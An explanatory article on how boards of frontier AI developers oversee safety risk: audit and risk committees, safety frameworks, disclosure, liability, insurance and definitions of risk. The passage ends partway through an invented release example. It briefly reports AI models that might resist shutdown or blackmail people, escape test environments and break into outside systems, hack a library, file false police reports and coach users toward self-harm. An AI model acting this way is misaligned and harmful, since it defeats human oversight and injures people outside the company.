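# Board oversight of safety risk at AI developers: how directors define and measure risk

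## Boards, their committees and the AI developers they oversee

In board oversight of safety risk, a company's directors supervise how its managers find and limit the harm its products might do to people. The most capable AI systems could harm people who own no shares in the company that built them and buy nothing from it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has warned that AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, an article on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's directors have to consider both that possible death toll and the company's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

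### What a board does and what it leaves to management

A board of directors is the highest governing body of a company. It supervises the chief executive officer (CEO) and other executives, who run the business from day to day. Most directors usually have other jobs and give the company only part of their time. The *Three Lines Model*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, is a widely used scheme for assigning work on risk. In this model, the board sets the company's aims and its risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to take to achieve them. The board gives management the money and authority to pursue those aims, and management reports back on results, forecasts and risk. Boards vary a good deal in how far they go into the detail. The IIA allows for boards that are more or less "hands on", and for a CEO who sits on the board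 or even chairs it.

A board's most direct power is to replace the CEO, but that power can be very hard to use in practice. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

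The complaint about candour points to a weakness that all boards share. Part-time directors know mostly what executives tell them, and executives may tell them what the directors would like to hear. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats this as a principal-agent problem in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the people who act for it hold the information. Many details of the OpenAI case are still private, and he says it is hard to tell what better reporting would have changed.

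### Audit, risk and safety committees

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors who study one subject and report to the full board. An audit committee oversees the accounts, the internal controls (the checks a company builds into its own procedures) and, often, risk management. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to have one (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). Some boards, especially in financial services, have a separate risk committee. It focuses more on future risks, and how much of each the company should accept, than on whether last year's figures are right.

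A safety committee covers a narrower subject than an audit or risk committee but considers more people. It examines the harm the company's products may do to anyone, including people whose injuries would never appear in the company's accounts. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, an audit committee would ask which security control failed and whether the company must report a loss. A risk committee would ask whether management had judged the chance of theft correctly. A safety committee would mainly ask what the thieves could now do to other people with the model. The same directors may sit on more than one of these committees, and a company may merge them. Anthropic's board, for example, has a single "safety and risk committee".

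### Who runs risks, who checks them and who audits the checks

Below the board, the IIA's model divides work on risk into three "lines", which are roles rather than departments. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product. They take the risks and remain responsible for managing them. The second line is specialists, for instance in security or compliance, who advise and monitor the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, whose staff test whether the controls work and report to the board as well as to management.

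At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model and the teams who sell access to it belong to the first line. A team that tests the model for dangerous abilities would ordinarily belong to the second. But Schuett observes that the people who build a model often run its evaluations too, and that they have strong incentives to release it, so they may play down a worrying result without quite meaning to. Moving the tests to a separate safety team helps, but according to the IIA, second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their advice forms part of management's decisions.

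Internal audit gets its independence from several arrangements. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its budget, and can meet the auditor without managers present. Auditors have free access to people and records. They do not help run the activities they audit, and they do not provide assurance on any activity they have recently managed. Schuett distinguishes the second and third lines by what each tells the directors. The chief risk officer, who leads risk management, reports how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive reports how far to trust that estimate, such as by reporting that the method behind it is flawed.

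The phrase "internal audit" causes some confusion in AI, where people also use it for any inspection of a model by the company that made it. In corporate governance it means the permanent function just described, which examines the company's risk management rather than the model itself. An internal auditor at an AI developer might sit in on meetings where staff discuss test results, or check whether colleagues take a safety policy seriously or follow it only as a formality. Outside auditors add a further check. Listed companies in the United States must hire one for their financial statements, and AI developers have brought in outside organisations such as METR, a research group, to evaluate models.

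Schuett concedes that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. When he wrote, he found no public sign of an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee at any leading developer. Anthropic's board committee is one change since then. The IIA published a new version of its Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026, among its *Statements of Position*. The new version is mainly for boards, but Protecht, a risk-management software vendor, judges it not materially different from the 2020 text.

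### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer builds frontier models, which are highly capable, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Because this definition is relative, a model can stop qualifying when more advanced ones appear. The relevant developers here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

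Ordinary risk management relies on a record of past failures, but frontier developers have little such record. Schuett lists several other difficulties they face: dangerous abilities can appear unpredicted, users find ways around safeguards, and a model can spread through theft or imitation. A company also cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.

AI developers have addressed safety risk mainly through safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which AI capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they require. Anthropic has its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI its *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, its *Frontier Safety Framework*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, thirteen more companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to publish their own frameworks. If a model reaches a certain level of ability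 (a capability threshold), certain protections must be in place before work continues.

These documents developed largely outside the profession that advises boards. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, were struck that the early frameworks generally did not build on or refer to the risk-management literature. A director who has spent years on a bank's audit committee may therefore find little in them that looks familiar.

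### Four points at which a board may be involved

A board may first become involved when it approves the safety framework. This decision is the closest to its usual work because the framework in effect sets out how much danger the company will accept and on what conditions. According to Schuett, Anthropic's policy required board approval for any update. Campos and colleagues recommend that a developer set its limits, and the measurements that show when it is near them, while it is still planning a model.

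The next decision is whether to start or pause a model's training. Campos and colleagues argue that an AI system, unlike an aircraft, can pose risks before it is put into use, for instance by escaping its developers' control during training. They want most of the preparation done before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and the commercial pressure to compromise grows as a release date approaches. If the required safeguards are out of reach, they argue, development should stop until they exist. The early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments of this kind. Schuett worries that a pause would be so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough, which is an argument for having someone else assess them.

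Board oversight of model releases has drawn the most attention. In September 2024 OpenAI reconstituted its Safety and Security Committee without Altman, who had been a member. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which could previously only make recommendations, gained authority to supervise the safety evaluations of new models and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic's filing raised the same issue for investors two years later. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges them to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold if the company missed a revenue target.

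The last point is the response to an incident, an event that broke a safety or security limit. Developers sometimes discover some of a model's abilities long after release, and outsiders can add others by training it further or connecting it to other software. Managers will usually act first, by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the model. Directors may then have to decide whether that was enough, whom the company should tell, and whether the framework they approved was at fault.

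The general theory of corporate governance does not specify how many of these decisions the board should make. A company can bring all of them to its directors, or have its executives decide and report to the board afterwards.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. Conventional corporations have no such requirement, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's charter states that its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic has warned investors that its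 structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The balancing requirement does not specify how much weight directors should give each interest. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, under a memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

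### The bodies at six companies

At most companies the shareholders elect the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic depart from this, each in its own way, while the boards of the larger technology groups oversee AI alongside many other businesses. The bodies to know are these:

- OpenAI: the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the operating company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined in 2026, as the OpenAI Foundation announced.
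- Anthropic: the board, its safety and risk committee, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects a majority of the directors.
- Alphabet, the parent of Google: the board's Audit and Compliance Committee, as of 2025.
- Meta: the board's Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, as of 2025.
- Microsoft: the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, whose remit in 2025 included responsible AI, alongside its audit committee.
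- SpaceX, the owner of xAI: the board of a company whose stock-market listing concentrated power with its CEO, Elon Musk, as The Straits Times reported.

The committees' names suggest that some of these companies assign the dangers of AI to the directors who oversee the accounts, while others treat them as a matter of public policy or as a separate subject. Directors and safety researchers may also mean different things by "risk". In the IIA's model, risk concerns the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and the board decides how much of it to take. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and think that regulators, not companies, should in principle set it.

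## Risk to the company and risk to the public

Enterprise risk and safety risk differ most clearly in who bears the loss. Enterprise risk is the chance that events reduce a company's value or stop it meeting its aims, and shareholders bear it. Safety risk is the chance that a developer's AI systems harm people, whether or not the company pays for the harm.

The risk to a company can be large when the risk to the public is small, and vice versa. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers who had no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If one of them left, shareholders would lose a great deal, but nobody would be hurt. In other cases, outsiders are harmed first. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition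 Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups suing five AI developers list several incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). These include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, an intrusion into an Australian government healthcare database and a false report sent to the Philadelphia police. The police have to spend time and money following up a false report, while the developer loses money only if a customer leaves, a regulator imposes a fine or a court awards damages.

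### Material facts and probable losses

Directors of listed American companies often treat risk as a question of what to disclose. Regulation S-K, a set of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares speculative or risky. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same test to buying and selling shares. It said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect on the company.

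The legal test for whether a loss matters to investors has no dollar figure. Accountants often start from 5% of profit, although the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on that number alone. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a loss of $1 billion is less than 0.1% of its value. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore be too small to matter to investors, unless it also drove away customers or brought in regulators.

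Under US accounting standards, a company records an uncertain loss, such as one from a lawsuit, only if the loss is probable, managers can reasonably estimate its amount, and the event behind it happened before the date of the accounts. The standards define "probable" as likely, without setting a percentage. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note to the accounts. If the chance is remote, the company can usually leave it out.

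Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement passes this test because the dispute was real and the parties had agreed on a sum. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. A 0.5% chance of a catastrophe next year fails the test, and accountants would record it as zero.

Accounts can also show a large loss when nobody has been harmed. Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, about $72 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can turn into shares) and similar instruments. The notes became a bigger liability because the company became more valuable.

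### How laws and frameworks define public harm

Definitions of risk written for AI safety start with harm to the public. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

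The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up case by case. Hindustan Times reports in *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* that eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Even if such cases led to more than 50 deaths in total, each would presumably count as a separate incident.

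A director could also misread the word "material" in SB 53, where it describes a danger to people and property, whether or not that danger matters to investors. In a prospectus (the document a company publishes for people who may buy its shares), "material" means important to an investor.

In banking, "systemic risk" is the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term for a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, but the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic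 operations.

OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack by an AI agent that killed 500 people and destroyed $20 billion of property would be large enough to meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's.

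None of these definitions depends on whether the developer would pay for the harm, so an audit committee that reviewed only material facts and probable losses could miss a danger that met every definition.

### Public harm in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 covers risks to both the company and the public. Its "risk factors", which could hurt an investment in the shares, take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250 pages. Length alone is weak evidence of candour, since companies going public commonly list many risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

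Anthropic states that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warns that models could resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. The same section also covers the risks that staff might leave and that neighbours might oppose a data centre.

In most of the passages that news outlets have quoted, Anthropic explains how a danger to the public could affect its business. Boston 25 News reports that if models develop too fast for adequate safeguards, the company expects more safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm, any of which "could adversely affect our business". According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company could lose customers and revenue and face liabilities if it fails to prevent a harmful use of its models. Anthropic also warns that an accident at another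 developer could hurt its business, even if its own models had harmed nobody, because the public backlash and new regulation would affect the whole industry.

The company would be among the first victims of some dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's models write a "large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model that acted against its developers' intentions could introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or into the training of later models. Even directors thinking only of shareholders would have good reason to guard against that.

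The focus on the business follows from the purpose of a prospectus. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law requires a company to warn the people buying its shares, and nobody asked the other people exposed to the risks. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" meant for the company's ability to grow.

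Human extinction, the greatest possible harm to the public, may have little effect on an AI developer's share price. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi writes that if the company's AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". A government bond would also pay nothing in that case, so the danger gives investors no financial reason to prefer one investment to another.

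Commentators disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company trying to go public. According to thezvi, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. They are applying different standards. Few companies have told investors that their product might end humanity, but a brief mention is restrained given that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI doing so at between 10% and 25%.

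In a draft from September 2026, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Shareholders and the public see those returns quite differently.

### Why shareholders' losses have a limit

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that its AI causes $20 trillion of harm to other people. The company could halve that chance by spending $20 billion a year on a precaution. The harm and the probability are invented, but the valuation is close to Anthropic's at its November 2026 initial public offering (IPO) price, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO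 vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

| | The public | Shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $20 trillion | At most $1.5 trillion |
| Expected loss per year | $100 billion | At most $7.5 billion |
| Expected loss per year with the precaution | $50 billion | At most $3.75 billion |
| Yearly saving from the precaution | $50 billion | At most $3.75 billion |
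| Yearly cost of the precaution | Nothing | $20 billion |

The precaution saves the public $30 billion a year more than it costs, but it leaves shareholders at least $16.25 billion a year worse off. If shareholders cared only about their money, they would pay at most $3.75 billion for it. The public would benefit even if the precaution cost the company $49 billion. A higher share price narrows this gap a little. Anthropic's value rose to around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and at that value shareholders would pay up to $5 billion.

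Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), showed that people and companies with too few assets to pay for all the harm they might do tend to take too little care. They also take up dangerous activities too often, since others bear part of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment has no effect on a defendant who cannot pay it.

Victims could not collect $1.5 trillion, because a company's market value mostly reflects the profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe would probably destroy those expectations. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi. The IPO was expected to bring in about $79.4 billion more. These sums total about $211 billion, or roughly 1% of the harm in the example. Anthropic also owes around $450 billion under cloud computing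 agreements, most of which it cannot cancel. If it went bankrupt, those suppliers would compete with the victims for the same money.

The limit hardly matters for smaller accidents. Anthropic could pay for $1 billion of damage, the threshold in SB 53, many times over. But an accident that caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, OpenAI's threshold, could use up all of OpenAI's cash. The judgment-proof problem is therefore most serious for the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

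The example is simplified. If victims could not prove whose model had harmed them, the company might survive and shareholders would lose less than the table shows. After a small accident, shareholders could lose more than the public does. A false police report wastes some of a city's detectives' time, but the developer could lose a large customer over it.

### Whether shareholders and directors also bear the public's loss

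Most large shareholders own shares in many companies. James Hawley and Andrew Williams, in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), called big pension funds and similar investors "universal owners" because their holdings span the whole economy. In a catastrophe, such an owner would lose money on its shares in the AI developer and on its other investments. Madison Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) used this reasoning to explain why large investors might press oil companies to cut emissions that damage the rest of their portfolios.

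Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the AI developer in the example. Its share of the cost of the precaution is $200 million a year, while the reduced danger to its shares in the developer is worth only $37.5 million. The fund would gain financially from the precaution only if the catastrophe would cost its other companies more than $6.5 trillion in total, about a third of the total harm. Losses that large seem plausible if the catastrophe shut down power grids or trade, but less so if the harm were mainly deaths, which affect a portfolio only through lost workers and customers.

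Diversified investors may therefore have reason to want protection against some catastrophes, but this helps only if they can influence the company. At Anthropic they have little power. A single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The founders probably have much of their own wealth in Anthropic rather than in a diversified portfolio. Diversified investors also may not want more caution, since they own the chipmakers, cloud providers and customers that profit when AI advances quickly. Many of the people at risk own no shares.

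Delaware law is a further obstacle. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, sued the company's directors, claiming that they pursued Meta's own value at the expense of the wider economy and so harmed diversified investors like him. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, whatever else those shareholders own. Directors of a public benefit corporation need McRitchie's argument less, because their balancing duty already allows them to consider the $50 billion that the precaution would save the public.

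Another version of the reply is that directors share the public's risk because they live in the same world, but for most catastrophes that risk is too small to give them much personal reason for caution. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, if the $20 trillion of harm consisted entirely of deaths, it would amount to about 1.5 million. If those deaths fell at random across the world, a director's own chance of dying would be about 1 in 5,000.

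A director acting purely out of self-interest would weigh what they stood to gain from the company against the loss of only their own life, or their family's lives, even though extinction would kill all 8 billion people.

AI leaders' behaviour suggests that personal fear does have some effect. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Thezvi, however, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Someone who feared for their life could reasonably take both positions, since a company that stops alone bears the full cost while its rivals' models remain dangerous. In a message after the IPO, Amodei nevertheless promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to bend to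 business pressure. Keeping that promise could mean paying for precautions like the one in the example, which shareholders would have a financial reason to oppose.

### What liability and insurance change

Courts can make a company compensate its victims, but only up to the amount the company has. How much this encourages the company to be careful depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If the shareholders' whole loss came from court awards, the $20 billion precaution would save them 0.25% of the company's value each year, so it would pay for itself only if the company were worth at least $8 trillion. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court regarded the precaution as reasonable care, a company that took it would escape liability, and the precaution would pay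 for itself at any company worth more than $4 trillion. This fits Shavell's finding that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause have a stronger reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. But $4 trillion is still far more than the company in the example is worth.

Contracts can also shift losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of another party without limit. These indemnities protect customers against ordinary claims but do not add to the money available after a catastrophe.

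Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a small accident showed that a developer had taken a much larger risk, one too large to insure, a court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. A developer whose agents hacked a library might owe far more than the cost of repairing the library's computers. But courts would have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, and American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

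A court order to stop an activity works even against a company that could never pay damages. The nonprofit groups that sued in November 2026 want a court to halt further development of the most advanced models, and in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times reports that after Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that direct regulation has an advantage over lawsuits for damages when those who cause harm cannot pay for it.

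Insurance could in principle solve the problem completely. An insurer covering the full $20 trillion would have to charge at least $100 billion a year. If it could check that the company had taken the $20 billion precaution, it could lower the premium by $50 billion, and the company would take the precaution to get the discount. But shareholders' expected loss without insurance is only $7.5 billion, so no company would buy this policy unless a government required it.

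Insurers probably couldn't sell such a policy either. Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that it could face "potentially significant uninsured losses", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers are already writing broad exclusions for AI into their policies while selling separate cover for it. The National Law Review compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when exclusions came first and a specialised market followed. The comparison is encouraging for ordinary AI failures, but less so for a catastrophe that harms a large share of policyholders at once, because insurers rely on most customers not claiming in the same year.

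Nuclear power is a precedent for compulsory insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any reactor. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. A similar arrangement for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, but $16 billion would cover less than 0.1% of the harm in the example.

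Directors' and officers' insurance, the kind that affects directors most personally, pays legal costs and damages when someone sues them over their decisions. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover. The insurance weakens the effect of lawsuits on directors because the insurer pays much of what they would otherwise lose. A higher premium may still get the board's attention, but it mainly measures the chance that someone will sue the directors.

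## Whether one idea of risk can cover both gains and losses

Insurers treat risk as something that can only go badly. The risk-management standards that many boards follow use the word more widely, so that an unexpected success counts as risk too. If that usage suits AI developers, directors could judge a model's release in one set of terms, comparing what the company and its customers might gain with what anyone might lose. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

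1. Risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether that effect is good or bad.
2. A company's objectives include value creation (taking chances to gain more) as well as value preservation (protecting what it already has).
3. The release of a model affects both objectives at once.
4. A board should therefore use a single measure that covers gains and losses together.

### The wording of the standards

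ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under a note to the definition, an effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected and can be "positive, negative or both". If a developer expects ten million subscribers and might get five million or twenty million, both possibilities count as risk. The standard gives the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value".

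COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations, states the premise about value most fully. Its framework, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), describes the subject as managing risk in "creating, preserving, and realizing value". It defines risk as the chance that something will happen to "affect the achievement of strategy and business objectives". COSO and WBCSD's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), a guide to environmental and social risks, makes explicit that this includes opportunities, such as a new market, as well as damage to revenue or reputation. *Creating and Protecting Value* (Anderson and Frigo, 2020) describes helping the organisation create and protect value as a primary oversight role of a board.

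COSO widened the definition for a practical reason: many companies had risk departments that worked in isolation and studied threats to a plan the company had already chosen. COSO argues that the worst losses of value usually come from the plan itself, either because it doesn't fit the company's mission or because of its consequences. At an AI developer, such a risk department might list every way thieves could steal a model without asking whether the company should have trained it.

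A single release brings in revenue, helps users and gives attackers a new tool, and a delay postpones all three. Safeguards also have mixed effects. A filter that stops a model from answering questions about dangerous viruses will turn away some biology students too.

### Objections to a two-sided definition

In ordinary speech, a risk is a chance of something bad, and safety engineers use the word in the same way. ISO's separate guide for people who write safety standards, Guide 51, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". COSO also has two definitions. The one in its internal control framework is "the possibility that an event will occur and adversely affect the achievement of objectives". Under that framework, companies should pass opportunities they notice to the people who set objectives, but finding opportunities is not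 part of internal control. An audit committee that oversees both internal control and enterprise risk therefore has two definitions of "risk" from COSO.

COSO gives an example of good news that fits the narrower definition of risk. A company plans to make 1,000 units and receives orders for 1,500. Sales beat the target, but overtime pushes up costs and customers wait longer. An AI developer might face a similar problem if demand for a popular model used up the computing power set aside for safety tests.

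Critics have attacked the ISO wording more directly. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, argued that the ISO vocabulary behind the standard failed to give consistent and meaningful definitions of many key concepts, above all risk (Aven, 2011). He returned to the subject in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (2017). Risk Doctor (2020), a risk-management consultancy, points out that if risk "is" an effect, then delays, accidents and lost market share are risks, although people normally think of them as the results of risks. Adams complained in *ISO 31000* that readers of the 2009 edition also needed a 15-page dictionary, with 49 definitions and 56 notes, to be sure what it meant.

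Some of this disagreement is about words, and a company could settle that part by calling possible harms "threats" and possible benefits "opportunities". People who work on safety can accept the ISO definition, and the European Union Agency for Railways quotes it in *Risk*, a glossary entry on safety culture. Confusion is most likely in summaries for busy directors. If a chief executive asks the board to accept "more risk", a director with a background in finance may think of a wider spread of profits, while a safety researcher thinks of more people being hurt.

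### Whose objectives count

A more serious objection is that ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives, so harm to an outsider counts only if it affects something the organisation is trying to achieve. Under a literal reading of this definition, a company that didn't care about safety would have no safety risk. In *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, Aven and Aven (2011) challenged both the ISO and COSO approaches by questioning whether the idea of risk should rest on meeting defined objectives at all.

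Defenders of the standards can fairly reply that a company may adopt the safety of outsiders as an objective. ISO 31000 counts anyone a decision can affect as a stakeholder, and COSO treats a strategy that conflicts with the company's mission as a risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written benefit to humanity into their stated purposes. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should also state how it deals with conflicting objectives, but the standard gives no method for dealing with them. The standard is being revised, and the Serbian standards institute's entry for the new draft, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), shows that the draft had reached the committee stage by 1 March 2026. The ISO committee responsible for the standard also has a working group on "societal risk management", a subject closer to the concerns of AI safety.

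Adding an objective does not change who receives the gains and who suffers the harm. An investor who gambles alone takes both the gains and the losses, but when a company releases a dangerous model, shareholders and customers collect most of the gains, while the victims may be people who never used it. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. After an AI catastrophe, the company might have too little money to compensate the victims, and any who died could not receive it.

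### Different methods for different risks

A board can use one word for risk and still manage different risks in different ways. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, sorted risks into three categories after a decade of field research in companies:

- Preventable risks arise inside the company and bring it no strategic benefit, like an employee's bribe or a breakdown in a routine process. The company should try to eliminate them, apart from small errors that would cost too much to avoid.
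- Strategy risks are ones that a company accepts in order to earn more, as a bank does when it lends money. The company should reduce the chance that they come true and prepare to contain the damage.
- External risks come from events that the company cannot prevent, such as natural disasters or political upheaval. It should try to foresee them and soften their effects.

According to Kaplan and Mikes, rules work well for preventable risks, but strategy risks call for open argument. Their main example is BP. Tony Hayward, who became its chief executive in 2007, promised to make safety his top priority, and BP told employees to put lids on their coffee cups when walking and not to text while driving. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had accepted the high risks of drilling there because of the value of the oil, so Kaplan and Mikes treat the drilling as a strategy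 risk.

The case also shows that Kaplan and Mikes's categories leave out who would be hurt. They sort risks only by whether the company can control them and whether it gains from them. The explosion killed 11 workers and the oil ruined fishing along the coast, yet the profits would have gone to BP's shareholders.

How an AI developer's board categorizes a risk may determine how much danger it accepts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. A test environment that models can escape looks like a preventable risk, which the company should eliminate. But testing a powerful model before anyone knows what it can do is part of OpenAI's strategy, and managers could present the escape as a risk that comes with that work. Directors who accepted this description would be more tolerant of another escape.

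Kaplan and Mikes describe how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, uses a review board to manage strategy risks in difficult engineering. Independent experts challenge the engineers' designs and decide how much spare money and time each part of a project needs. A small extension of an earlier mission might need a reserve of 10% to 20%, and an entirely new component 50% to 75%. The laboratory has deferred or cancelled projects that could not cover their reserves. The board meets only once or twice a year, which is enough because the risks of spaceflight change slowly. AI developers would need faster oversight, perhaps from risk managers like those JP Morgan's private bank placed beside its investment managers. Kaplan and Mikes warn that these managers can "go native" and start helping to make deals instead of questioning them.

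### One release, two answers

In this invented example, a developer can release a model now or first spend 60 days improving its safeguards. Releasing it now would earn the company $8 billion more. Waiting would cut the chance that the model causes $1 trillion of harm from 0.1% to 0.01%. The board has set a risk tolerance of 0.01% for a catastrophe of this size.

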